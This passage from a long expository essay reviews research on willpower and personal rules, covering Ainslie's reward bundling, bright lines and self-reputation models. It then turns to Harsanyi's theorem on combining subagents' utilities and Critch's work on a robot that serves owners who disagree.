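Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues made a similar comparison in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* in 2011, with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. The students made four decisions about real money, two weeks apart. Smokers chose the larger, later sums more often when the researchers suggested that they think of the decisions as a series, or required them to apply their first decision to all four, and the effect grew with experience. Non-smokers showed no change in either condition.

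The researchers had predicted this difference, reasoning that people without an addiction already tend to see such choices as a series. They may be right, but this explanation makes bundling hard to refute, because both an effect and the lack of one count in its favour. An independent measure of how much each person already bundles choices would make it easier to test. The groups were also small, presumably with about ten smokers in each.

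The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019) counted four bundling experiments, three of which found an effect. It also notes that in both the Kirby and the Hofmeyr studies, forcing people to choose for the whole series worked better than the suggestion did. The arithmetic of self-prediction implies this result, because a forced choice settles all the later ones, whereas a free choice only changes their probability.

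Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, argue that neither study had shown bundling in people. Kirby and Guastello never offered the later choices they had promised, and they revealed their hypothesis by telling the third group that present choices predict later ones. Hofmeyr and colleagues set the sums on offer according to each student's earlier answers, which can give students a reason to misreport their preferences. Both studies also ignored that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is getting more dollars, an omission that makes people look more impatient than they are.

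Their own experiment used 230 students at Georgia State University. Each student made 70 choices between a sum of money and a larger sum 28 days later, and rolled dice to decide which choice would count for payment. Some students saw one pair of sums at a time. Others saw a series of two or three pairs, 35 days apart, and in some of these sessions they could choose differently for each pair. The researchers estimated that an exponential curve described 29.5% of choices better than a hyperbolic one when students saw single pairs, and 73.7% when they saw a series (p = 0.021). The share was higher for three pairs than for two. Replacing the hyperbola with the beta-delta formula gave almost the same figures.

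This is the best evidence that free choices become more consistent in a series. Students who could have taken the smaller sum today and the larger one next month mostly chose the same way both times. But they made all the choices in one sitting, so nobody had to resist a later temptation when it arrived. Clicking the same side every time also takes the least effort, which could explain some of the consistency without any bundling.

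Just noticing that more choices are coming can even weaken self-control. Someone who looks ahead to a week of breakfasts may have the pastry today and plan on porridge for the other six days. Looking ahead helps only if the person treats today's breakfast as evidence about the rest, and the direct support for that step is the suggestion's effect on choices about pizza and on a few smokers.

### Exceptions and bright lines

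Since 124 is more than 114, a person with a rule always has something to gain from a reason why today does not count. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues give examples of such reasons: it is New Year's Eve, the person is on holiday, or they will never be able to eat this dish again. On this view, rationalising means separating the present choice from the category the rule covers.

Some exceptions to a personal rule are harmless. A jogger who takes a day off for a birthday has no new reason to expect to skip the next wet Tuesday, because birthdays come once a year and the jogger can't arrange another. "I've had a hard day" is a worse excuse because it will be available again tomorrow. A pianist who accepts it tonight can expect to accept it again, and so goes back to deciding about each dinner separately.

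Ainslie and colleagues take another case from the economist Thomas Schelling, who gave up smoking after several false starts. A smoker promises to pay a fine whenever friends or family catch them smoking, and then starts arranging solitary trips out of town. Schelling thought that most addicts succeed only after a series of failures because they have to learn from experience which of their policies have loopholes like this.

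Ainslie borrows the legal term "bright line" for a boundary that leaves no room for argument. "No alcohol" is a bright line, but "two drinks" is not, because most reasons for stopping at two would serve about as well for stopping at three. The drinker also has to decide, after two drinks, how large a drink is and whether the wine with dinner counts. Each of these questions gives the short-range interest a way to justify another drink, and if the limit has moved once, the drinker has less reason to expect the new one to hold. With "no alcohol", the first sip is plainly a breach, and the drinker will find it hard to describe it as anything else the next day.

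The bright line need not be the better policy in itself. Two drinks a night might give someone more pleasure at little risk, if they could rely on stopping there. A person who chooses abstinence gives up that pleasure for a rule they can trust themselves to keep. Ainslie similarly interprets the Alcoholics Anonymous teaching that members are helpless against drink as a warning against the compromises that ordinary self-control invites.

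Dieters are worse off because they cannot give up eating. They can set bright lines, such as no dessert or no food after eight in the evening, but they can still overeat without crossing them. The argument for bright lines is plausible and fits what clinicians see, but none of the bundling experiments compared a sharp rule with a vague one.

### How close bundling comes to consistency

With a single pair of rewards, a hyperbolic discounter values the larger reward at 1.25 times the smaller two days before the choice, but at only 0.83 times the smaller at the moment of choice. An exponential discounter's ratio would stay constant. If the hyperbolic discounter adds up the values across five pairs, the ratio falls only from 1.38 to 1.06, so the larger rewards remain preferred throughout.

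Summed hyperbolic curves are therefore closer to exponential curves, but not exponential. Adding more pairs to the series brings them closer, though slowly. Even with a thousand pairs, the ratio falls from 1.57 two days before the choice to 1.41 at the moment of choice.

Even with grouping, a person's choices can still depart from their plans. In the five-pair example, the larger rewards are together worth only 7 more than the smaller ones. If today's smaller reward were worth 70 instead of 60, the person would take it, even at the loss of the whole series of larger rewards. Similarly, someone whose rule stops them from eating supermarket ice cream may break it for dessert at a very good restaurant.

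Within those limits, someone who follows a rule can look like a consistent maximiser. They do in the evening what they planned in the morning, and an exponential curve may fit their choices well. The simple sum predicts that choosing in series makes people more patient as well as more consistent. In the 2018 experiment, series made the students' choices more consistent, but their estimated discount rates did not fall significantly.

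Ainslie and colleagues suggest that people may adopt different rules for discounting in different parts of life. Someone might consider it a lapse to pay more than the going rate of interest, and so handle loans much as an economics textbook recommends, yet have no comparable rule about food. An exponential curve estimated from that person's borrowing would predict their next loan but not their choices about food. A dieter who does have a rule about food still values tonight's ice cream, considered alone, more than what skipping it tonight adds to the diet, and will skip it only while they expect the rule to last.

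## Whether personal rules bind, and what they cost

Only the person who made a personal rule enforces it, and that person can drop it whenever a temptation, such as ice cream during a diet, looks better than keeping the rule. Ainslie uses game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why people keep such rules anyway.

### A prisoner's dilemma between successive selves

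In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If the same two people play many times, cooperation can last, because each can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round.

Ainslie treats a person's successive motivational states as the players. We can call these states "selves", where a self is only the person as they are motivated at one time. Tonight's self and next week's self both want long-term sobriety, but only tonight's self wants to get drunk tonight. The earlier example of five choices between 60 now and 100 a day later has the same structure. The table shows what each combination is worth to the person on the first day.

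| | Waits on the four later occasions | Gives in on the four later occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Waits today | 114 | 97 |
| Takes the 60 today | 124 | 107 |

Taking the 60 today is worth 10 more in either column, but giving in every time is worth 107, compared with 114 for waiting every time.

Bratman objected that a later self cannot punish an earlier one. If someone drinks tonight, nothing they do tomorrow can make tonight's self worse off. The threat of punishment that sustains cooperation between two people therefore seems to be missing within one person.

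Ainslie agrees that later selves don't retaliate, but thinks the loss of confidence after a lapse has the same effect. If a recovering alcoholic drinks tonight, tomorrow's self will have no wish for revenge but will drink because restraint will seem like a waste. Tonight's self can foresee this.

Clinicians see people suddenly lose control after a single lapse, which they call the abstinence violation effect. One explanation is that the first drink physically stimulates the appetite for alcohol. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing they had drunk alcohol led to craving, but the alcohol itself did not. This is good evidence against the physical explanation. It fits Ainslie's account, but it also fits the simpler idea that expecting alcohol's effects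 makes people want more alcohol.

A different difficulty comes from game theory. On the fifth and last occasion in the example, there is no later restraint to protect, so the person takes 60 over 50. If they can foresee this, the fourth choice has no effect on the fifth, and they may as well give in on the fourth occasion too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier occasion, back to the first. A diet usually has no known last day, so the argument doesn't apply to it. But a rule with a fixed end, such as giving up alcohol for January, should then be hard to keep, unless something else is at stake.

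### Whether today's choice is a cause or a sign

Ainslie and John Monterosso devised a thought experiment in which an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that they will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever they do now. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead promises that the smoker will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. In each case the angel has fixed the column of the table, and taking the reward is better in both columns. Ainslie concludes that refusing matters only as a precedent. The thought experiment gives good reason to think that restraint depends on some link between today's choice and later ones, but it doesn't show what the link is.

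Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, asks whether beliefs such as "if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future" might only give people information about what they are like. Bratman's doubt about the pianist is similar, and Scott-Kakures thinks it is still pressing. Someone who thinks "I refused yesterday, so I'll refuse today" seems to be forecasting their own behaviour when they should be deciding what to do.

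Suppose each dieter has either a strong or a weak will and can't change it. Refusing dessert tonight is then evidence that the dieter will do well for the rest of the month, but it doesn't help cause that. Now suppose tomorrow's self will remember tonight and try harder if tonight went well. Refusing tonight then helps cause the next refusal, because tomorrow's self will take it as evidence about the dieter and act on it.

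Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, separates what a choice causes from what it is a sign of. In Holton's version, a billionaire lets you take either Box A alone or both Box A and Box B. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains $1 million if the billionaire predicted last night that you would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. If his predictions are right 99% of the time, people who take Box A alone get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking Box A alone, whatever Box A contains.

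If willpower is fixed, refusing dessert to prove that one has a strong will is like leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem to prove that Box A is full, since neither choice can change what it is meant to prove. But if tonight's choice affects what tomorrow's self does, the comparison fails, because the later choices aren't settled yet.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) poses a second puzzle, about intentions. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours before the time to drink. You know tonight that by then you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. Kavka rules out using side bets, hypnotists or forgetting the relevant facts to form the intention.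 He allows that promising yourself to drink might work if you were one of the "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such a promise.

On the causal reading of personal rules, those people are not so strange. If you depend on resolutions, for instance to stay off cigarettes, breaking one may reduce your confidence in the rest. If that confidence matters more to you than avoiding a day of illness, you have a reason to drink even after the money arrives, and so you can intend to drink. The weak point is that the offer is so unusual that most people could pour the toxin away and reasonably see no connection with their smoking. If drinking is instead only a sign of what you intended at midnight, you have no reason to drink, because the bank has already either paid you or not.

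The causal reading therefore better explains why keeping a rule could be reasonable. But people may also act on signs alone. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) cites an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, who asked people to hold a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the pain was a sign of a healthy heart kept their hand in longer, and those who believed it was a sign of an unhealthy one took it out sooner. Neither choice could have changed their hearts. Someone might similarly keep a rule against dessert partly to get good news about themselves.

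Ainslie (2007), in *Thought Experiments on Will*, defends such puzzles on the grounds that controlled experiments cannot examine a mental process once it feeds back into itself. The puzzles help show what each theory implies, but intuitions about angels and billionaires are weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment, which measured what people did.

### Willpower as a reputation with oneself

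Bénabou and Tirole criticize Ainslie for not clearly explaining why one lapse should make another more likely. They propose that people do not know how much willpower they have and forget how their cravings felt, so they judge themselves by their past actions.

Their model follows a person through two periods, such as the two days of a weekend. Each morning, the person either indulges at once, for a payoff of a, or tries to hold out and faces a craving in the afternoon. Giving in to the craving brings a later payoff of b, while persevering brings a larger one, B, but causes discomfort c. During the craving, this discomfort feels like c/β, where β is the person's willpower, a number no greater than 1.

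The person's β is either high or low and stays the same on both days. They find out which it is during a craving but cannot recall it the next morning. If they gave in, they will remember doing so with probability λ. Bénabou and Tirole support these assumptions with research in which patients remembered painful medical procedures differently from how they had reported them at the time, and with evidence that people remember their successes better than their failures.

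With nothing else at stake, a person with high willpower perseveres and a person with low willpower gives in. A weak-willed person will hold out on the first day only if

c/β − (B − b) ≤ δ × λ × (value of a clean record − value of a known lapse)

The left side is how far the discomfort exceeds the benefit of persevering, as it feels at the time. The right side is the reputation the person stands to lose, reduced by the chance that they will forget the lapse and by δ, the ordinary discounting between one day and the next.

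For example, let a = 3, b = 5, B = 10 and c = 2, with β = 1/2 for the strong-willed and 1/3 for the weak-willed. Persevering is worth 5 more than giving up. The craving feels like 4 to the strong-willed, so they persevere. It feels like 6 to the weak-willed, so the gain from persevering is 1 too small for them.

Suppose the immediate pleasure is worth 3 but feels like 6 on Sunday morning. Trying to hold out is worth 8 to someone strong-willed and 5 to someone weak-willed, so a person will try only if they think they have at least a one-in-three chance of being strong-willed. If they remember lapsing on Saturday, they know they are weak-willed, indulge straight away and get 3. Otherwise they try, and even a weak-willed person gets 5. A clean record is therefore worth 2 to the weak-willed. If δ is 1, this gain makes up the shortfall on Saturday whenever they are at least 50% likely to remember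 a lapse.

A weak-willed person who starts with enough confidence therefore holds out on Saturday and gives in on Sunday afternoon, when there is no reputation left to protect. This answers the difficulty about rules with a known last day. The first choice matters even with only two occasions, because the person is unsure of their own willpower.

Confidence itself affects whether people try to resist temptation. Suppose someone starts out believing there is only a one-in-four chance that they are strong-willed. If weak-willed people always held out on Saturday, this person would learn nothing from having held out, and would not try on Sunday. With perfect memory, weak-willed people instead hold out two times in three, which makes a clean record just encouraging enough for the person to try again. Bénabou and Tirole argue that a child whose parents force them to behave likewise learns nothing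 about their own will, so an unconfident child may grow into an adult who does not try.

Rules become too rigid when the strength of the craving varies. When the craving is unusually strong, giving in may be sensible, and the person would have agreed to it in advance. But if they cannot check later how strong the craving was, giving in will look like weakness, so even a strong-willed person may hold out when it is not worth it. Bénabou and Tirole find that this is more likely when people have little confidence in themselves and when excuses are hard to verify.

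Ainslie considers the forgetting a roundabout addition, which Bénabou and Tirole need because they start from a version of the beta-delta formula. On his view, hyperbolic discounters who are unsure what they will do next already have enough reason to watch their own choices. But the hyperbola explains why a person values a long run of restraint much better than it explains why one lapse should change their expectations so much. Bénabou and Tirole's model explains the effect of a lapse more fully, but it depends heavily on poor memory. A good test of the model would be whether a diary of lapses strengthens a rule, as it should by raising λ, and whether an accurate diary of cravings weakens it, as it should because someone who already knows their own β has no reputation to protect. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation supports rules, and they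 rely on Kirby and Guastello's bundling experiment as the nearest evidence.

### Rival accounts of willpower

Defenders of resolute choice explain willpower without bargaining. Bratman (2005) describes someone who would enjoy a second glass of wine at dinner but would be unable to work afterwards. If they have already decided to have only one glass, they can decline to reconsider. In *Faces of Intention* (1999), Bratman gives two reasons for treating plans as settled. People have too little time and attention to keep deciding from scratch, and they can't coordinate their activities unless they can predict what they will do.

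These are good reasons for having plans, and much everyday self-control probably consists of not thinking about the alternative. But Ainslie objects that people sometimes reconsider a plan while tempted and keep to it anyway, which a policy of not reconsidering cannot explain. He quotes the psychologist William James, who described an effort of will in which "both alternatives are steadily held in view".

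Roy Baumeister and Mark Muraven proposed that the will works like a muscle, which tires with use and grows stronger with exercise. In their experiments, people who had done one unpleasant task did worse on an unrelated task that also required self-control. But in 2006 Muraven found the same drop in people who only expected an unpleasant task, who can't have used up any strength yet. Ainslie infers that people run out of willingness, perhaps because they feel they have been good enough for one day. A large replication led by Martin Hagger in 2016 found that doing a first task had little or no effect on self-control in the second.

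The muscle theory also doesn't easily explain why the same will is so much stronger against some temptations than others. According to older studies that Ainslie cites, most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stop drinking, but only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off for long. Ainslie attributes the difference to dieters' lack of bright lines, though the body's response to weight loss may also explain much of it.

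The behavioural psychologists Howard Rachlin and Gene Heyman think people learn to choose whole patterns of behaviour because the patterns are more rewarding than the separate acts. This is close to Ainslie's view, and it has the advantage of not dividing the person into successive selves, an idea Rachlin rejects. But people who know that sobriety is the better pattern still want a drink. Ainslie thinks they need something to stop them from making an exception tonight, and that the fear of setting a precedent does this.

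For decades, Ainslie used "willpower" to mean only resolve, in which a person resists because more than the present reward seems to be at stake. "Willpower with and without effort" adds suppression, in which a person blocks out the temptation or avoids re-evaluating it. Suppression takes effort and soon fails on its own, but it can help someone keep a resolution through a moment of temptation. Adding it lets Ainslie accommodate his rivals' evidence, including Bratman's diner and much of the laboratory research on self-control. He sees habits as mostly old bargains that the person no longer contests.

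Ainslie says that resolve need not take effort. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath report that abstaining that day is easy. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction between resolve and suppression but argue that such people are following a stable habit that resulted from earlier resolve. The disagreement is partly about words, since on either description a rule can become easy to keep once the person stops expecting to break it.

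It is uncertain how often any of this succeeds. *Willpower is overrated*, another commentary on Ainslie's article, reports that people resisted temptation fairly well in some field studies but succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts in another.

### Why the same incentives can lead to sobriety or relapse

Suppose two equally impatient people face the choices in the table above. The first believes that if they wait today they will keep waiting, and that if they give in today they will keep giving in. For them, waiting is worth 114 and giving in is worth 107, so they wait. The second has failed many times and expects to give in later whatever they do today. For them, waiting today is worth only 97 and giving in is still worth 107, so they take the 60. Each person's behavior then confirms what they expected, so both patterns can last.

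Situations like this have multiple equilibria, meaning that the same incentives can produce more than one stable outcome, and small events can decide which one occurs. Ainslie gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who notices that they are putting off an unrelated task and takes this as a sign that their will is weaker than they thought. They may become stricter about drinking to prove themselves wrong, or they may lose so much confidence in their will that they have little left to lose by drinking.

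At the extreme, Ainslie compares an addict to a bankrupt person. The addict has broken every promise to themselves that they can think of, and no new one is believable enough to motivate abstinence. He argues that harsher punishment often fails because it gives such a person more incentive to abstain, when they lack credibility with themselves. The advice of Alcoholics Anonymous to stay sober one day at a time makes sense on this account, because it requires very little self-trust at first.

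Economists generally want a model to predict one outcome from a person's incentives. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine model a long-run self that restrains a series of short-run selves, and they count the model's single equilibrium as an advantage. The simple weekend model also has only one, under the natural assumption that remembering a lapse never raises a person's confidence. But Bénabou and Tirole find several equilibria once circumstances vary, because a person can interpret the same lapse as weakness or as bad luck. If people know their own willpower and the choice repeats forever, there are infinitely many.

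Ainslie accepts that his theory can't predict what an individual will do from their incentives alone. He thinks it can still predict how populations behave, much as water flows downhill although the path of each molecule is chaotic. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since it can explain both the person who stays sober and the one who relapses. To test it, researchers would have to measure what people expect themselves to do before temptation arrives, then check whether those expectations predict who holds out.

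### The costs of living by rules

A person with rules has to decide which rule a choice falls under, and this can matter more than what the choice is worth. Chip Heath and Jack Soll found that students were less willing to pay for entertainment if they had already spent money on something similar that week, such as a restaurant meal. Losing the same amount to a parking ticket didn't have this effect, though it left them with just as little money. Bénabou and Tirole cite the finding as an example of personal rules about money.

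When a rule keeps failing in one kind of situation, a person can stop applying it there to protect it elsewhere. Ainslie's examples are people who conclude "I have to smoke after a meal" or that they can't make themselves speak in public. Trying again would risk another failure, which might spread to rules that still work. The person therefore treats a seemingly voluntary act as a symptom they cannot control, and it stays outside their control because they have stopped trying.

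Rules also give people a reason to deceive themselves. If a lapse damages a person's confidence only when they notice it, they gain by not noticing it, or by redescribing it so that it doesn't count as a lapse. Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec showed that people deceive themselves even for trivial gains when the standard they judge themselves by is vague enough. But a person who becomes good at this loses the rule's protection. In the weekend example, weak-willed people no longer hold out on Saturday if they are less than 50% likely to remember a lapse.

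Personal rules can also become compulsions. Someone who isn't sure how they will later judge today's choice has a reason to stay well away from anything that might break the rule. They may then start to count borderline choices as lapses too, which makes the rule stricter. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that miserliness, workaholism and anorexia can develop from rules in this way.

Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson found a milder version among people choosing which prize they would receive if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value. They said they would have spent the cash on something useful, such as rent. When the alternative to cash was credit towards grocery bills, 92% took the cash. Those who chose luxuries were apparently committing themselves in advance to a pleasure their own rules would have prevented.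 Some of them may have found it hard to spend money on themselves for reasons unrelated to reputation.

Scott-Kakures adds that, according to Ainslie, rules can weaken the appetite for the rewards they are meant to secure, so a very efficient will may obtain less reward. In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, Ainslie concludes that people can achieve only partial consistency, and that the most effective way to achieve it has compulsive side effects.

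### Whether the rule-follower is a maximiser

On Ainslie's account, a person with a rule still chooses whatever has the greatest discounted value at each moment, counting the choice's effect on their expectations. In that sense they are always maximising, but not with one fixed utility function, because the rule doesn't change their hyperbolic discounting.

An observer could restore a single function by counting "keeping the rule" as part of the outcome. That function will predict the person's choices as long as the rule's boundaries don't change. But if the person decides one evening that holidays don't count, they will eat the dessert they refused the day before, even though the dessert, the diet and their impatience are the same. The observer would then have to revise the function after the fact. A person who lives by rules is therefore regular in the areas the rules cover, but only approximately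 a maximiser.

Regular behaviour can also be wasteful. Colin Camerer and colleagues found in 1997 that many New York cab drivers seemed to work until they reached a daily earnings target and then stop, though a later study by Henry Farber disputed this. Suppose a driver with a target of $150 earns $30 an hour on a busy day and $15 an hour on a slow one. The driver works 5 hours on the busy day and 10 on the slow day, and makes $300. Working 10 hours on the busy day and 5 on the slow one would earn $375 for the same 15 hours.

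The driver may have a reason to keep the target anyway. Driving is tedious, and every day the driver is tempted to go home early. The rule "stop at $150" is easy to check. The rule "work longer when business is good" would earn more, but a driver who tried to follow it could treat any slow afternoon as a reason to go home.

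## Adding the parts' goals into one utility function

A personal rule makes someone's choices more regular without combining the goals behind them. A more direct way to get coherence from competing parts is to weight each part's utility, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a coherent whole has to choose this way if it respects its parts' unanimous preferences.

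### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi was writing about ethics. His parts were the members of a society, and his whole was an observer judging what would be best for them all. But the mathematics works just as well for the parts of one agent. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give three premises:

- Each part's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility.
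- The whole's preferences satisfy them too.
- The whole respects unanimity. If every part is indifferent between two options, so is the whole. If at least one part prefers the first option and no part prefers the second, the whole prefers the first.

The options include gambles, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. It follows that

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Here W is the whole's utility, each U is a part's utility, each a is a positive weight, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

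*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example of two people sharing fruit to explain where the addition comes from. A similar argument works for the dieter. Suppose one part of the dieter cares only about the diet and another only about taste, and they rate four meals as follows.

| Meal | Diet part | Taste part |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen yoghurt | 0.6 | 0.7 |
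| Ice cream | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt chips | 0 | 0 |

Compare two gambles. One gives a 50% chance of yoghurt and a 50% chance of burnt chips. The other gives a 30% chance of salad, a 35% chance of ice cream and a 35% chance of burnt chips. The diet part expects 0.3 from either gamble, and the taste part expects 0.35 from either. Both parts are indifferent, so the whole must be indifferent as well. If we set the whole's utility for burnt chips at 0, half its utility for yoghurt equals 0.3 times its utility for salad plus 0.35 times its utility for ice cream. Doubling everything gives

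W(yoghurt) = 0.6 × W(salad) + 0.7 × W(ice cream)

This is a weighted sum of the two parts' ratings of yoghurt. The diet part's weight is the value the whole agent gives to salad, and the taste part's weight is the value the whole agent gives to ice cream. The same steps work for any other meal.

Other ways of combining the ratings break one of the premises. Suppose the whole tries to be fair by scoring each meal at the lower of the two parts' ratings. Salad and ice cream then score 0, and plain crackers, which both parts rate at 0.4, score 0.4. If the whole is offered a coin flip between salad and ice cream, it chooses the crackers instead, because the flip always ends in a meal that scores 0. But both parts prefer the flip, since each expects 0.5 from it. The whole could avoid this conflict by taking the lower of the parts' expected utilities, which gives the flip a score of 0.5. But then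 it prefers a flip between two meals it scores equally to either meal, which violates independence. Some critics of Harsanyi think a fair observer should violate independence in cases like this, because the flip gives each side a chance.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights. If the diet and taste parts each have a weight of 1, yoghurt scores 1.3 and beats salad and ice cream, which score 1 each. If the diet part's weight is 2 and the taste part's is 1, salad beats yoghurt by 2 to 1.9. If the diet part's weight is 1 and the taste part's is 3, ice cream beats yoghurt by 3 to 2.7. All three dieters satisfy the theorem, so we can't predict what someone will eat just from knowing that they satisfy it.

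The weights are hard to choose because multiplying all the taste part's ratings by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers would use different weights. Some later economists rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and weight them equally. For subagents, this would oddly count a part with a mild preference about socks as much as a part that wants to avoid starvation.

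The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities come from choices between gambles, so they reflect attitudes to risk and may not measure how strongly anyone wants something or how much they benefit from it. Mongin and Pivato reply that extra assumptions could make the utilities measure these things, though each set of assumptions needs its own defence. The dispute matters a great deal for deciding what a society ought to do, but less here, because a whole that maximises a weighted sum behaves like a single maximiser whatever the utilities measure.

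A bigger limitation for our question is that Harsanyi's theorem assumes the whole is coherent. It describes what a coherent whole looks like if it respects unanimity, but it doesn't establish that competing parts will form one. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to Bales's board. The board's majority votes respect unanimity, since an option that all three members prefer always wins, but they are cyclic.

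A separate reason to expect parts to settle on fixed weights is that changing weights can leave every part worse off. Suppose the dieter's weights are 2 to 1 in favour of the diet on Monday and 3 to 1 in favour of taste on Tuesday. The dieter eats salad and then ice cream, and each part gets a total of 1 over the two days. Yoghurt on both days would have given the diet part 1.2 and the taste part 1.4.

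In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017) proves a general version of this point. If the parts choose a complete plan at the outset and may draw lots between plans, then any Pareto efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities. A plan is Pareto efficient if no other plan is better for one part without being worse for another. The whole doesn't have to be coherent beforehand, but the parts must agree on a complete plan, so the result doesn't cover Bales's board, which votes on one pair of options at a time.

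Harsanyi's result also survives some weakening of its premises. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if the whole departs from unanimity by no more than a certain amount, its utility function is within half that amount of some weighted sum. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the theorem to parts and wholes that leave some options unranked. They represent such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one, and the whole's set consists of weighted sums of the parts' functions. Disagreement about facts and differences in patience are more serious problems for the theorem.

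### Parts that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem applies when the parts agree on probabilities, as people can about roulette. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that it becomes an impossibility result when the parts have their own probabilities, as people betting on a horse race do. If two parts have different goals and different probabilities but rank at least one pair of options the same way, a whole with one set of probabilities and one utility function can't always respect their unanimous preferences.

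With two parts and two possible states of the world, such as sun and rain, the whole's expected utility has two terms, one for each state. The weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities has four terms, one for each part in each state. The four terms reduce to two for every possible option only if the parts share their probabilities, share their utilities, or one of them has no weight.

Critch asks what an efficient plan would look like, without requiring the whole to have beliefs of its own. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

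If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If they instead program it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, which is a bet on the colour.

Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that a robot with fixed weights would never carry out the bet. If Alice's share of the weight is below a third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between a third and two thirds, it always splits the cake, and above two thirds, it always gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly a third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but one of the owners still can't expect more than 20.

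An efficient robot has to change the weights as it learns. At each step, it maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities Alice and Bob originally gave to what the robot has observed. E₁ and E₂ are the utilities each would now expect from an action, according to their own beliefs. If the starting weights are equal, seeing a red cake changes the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1:1 to 0.9:0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob.

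If the disagreement lasts, small differences compound. Suppose one part assigns a 60% chance to rain each day and another assigns 40%. Each wet day multiplies the first part's relative weight by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. After seven wet days out of ten, the ratio is about 5 to 1. After sixty wet days out of a hundred, it is over 3,000 to 1, and the part that predicted badly has almost no influence, even on decisions unrelated to the weather.

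Whether the robot is coherent depends on how we describe outcomes. Its choices show no fixed preference between Alice and Bob if we record only how it divides the cake. If we also record the colour, we can fit a utility function to its choices, but under that function the robot cares about colour, which neither owner does. Critch describes the robot less artificially, as acting like a single agent who thinks that a hidden coin toss decided both how the world works and whose goals are right. As the evidence supports Alice's view of the world, this agent becomes more confident that her goals are right. Critch suggests that a person made of such parts might feel that they were answering a moral question by observing the world.

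A good objection to the bet, though, is that it produces less total utility than splitting the cake, if Alice's and Bob's utilities count equally. Whatever colour the cake is, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while splitting it gives a total of 40. The bet attracts both of them only because they disagree, and at least one of them must be badly wrong. If two parts of an agent could compare their evidence, they might do better to settle the disagreement first. Critch assumes that Alice and Bob have already compared their evidence, know each other's beliefs, and don't want to change their minds. This seems more realistic for two countries negotiating over an AI system, one of his examples, than for parts of one brain that share a memory.

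The plan also requires Bob to accept getting nothing once he sees a red cake. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if both sides remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. An efficient plan isn't necessarily acceptable to both sides, because a robot that always ignored Bob would also be efficient. If the robot has to ask its owners what they want, each has a reason to exaggerate. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also criticises weighted sums, prefers to think of such systems as coalitions.

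### Parts that differ in patience

Suppose the parts agree about the facts but one is more patient than the other. Both discount exponentially, so neither would ever change its mind if it were in charge. With each period of delay, a reward keeps 90% of its value for the patient part and 50% for the impatient part. The whole agent gives the parts equal weight, so it values a delayed reward at the average of their two values.

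| Periods of delay | Patient part | Impatient part | Whole | Fraction left from the period before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

If the whole can have 10 now or 13.5 next period, it takes the 10, because the later reward is worth 13.5 × 0.70 = 9.45 to it. If both rewards are two periods further away, the 10 is worth 5.3 and the 13.5 about 5.8, so the whole plans to wait for the 13.5. Once those two periods have passed, it will value the rewards at 10 and 9.45 again and switch to the 10. The patient part would have waited in both cases, and the impatient part would have taken the 10 in both.

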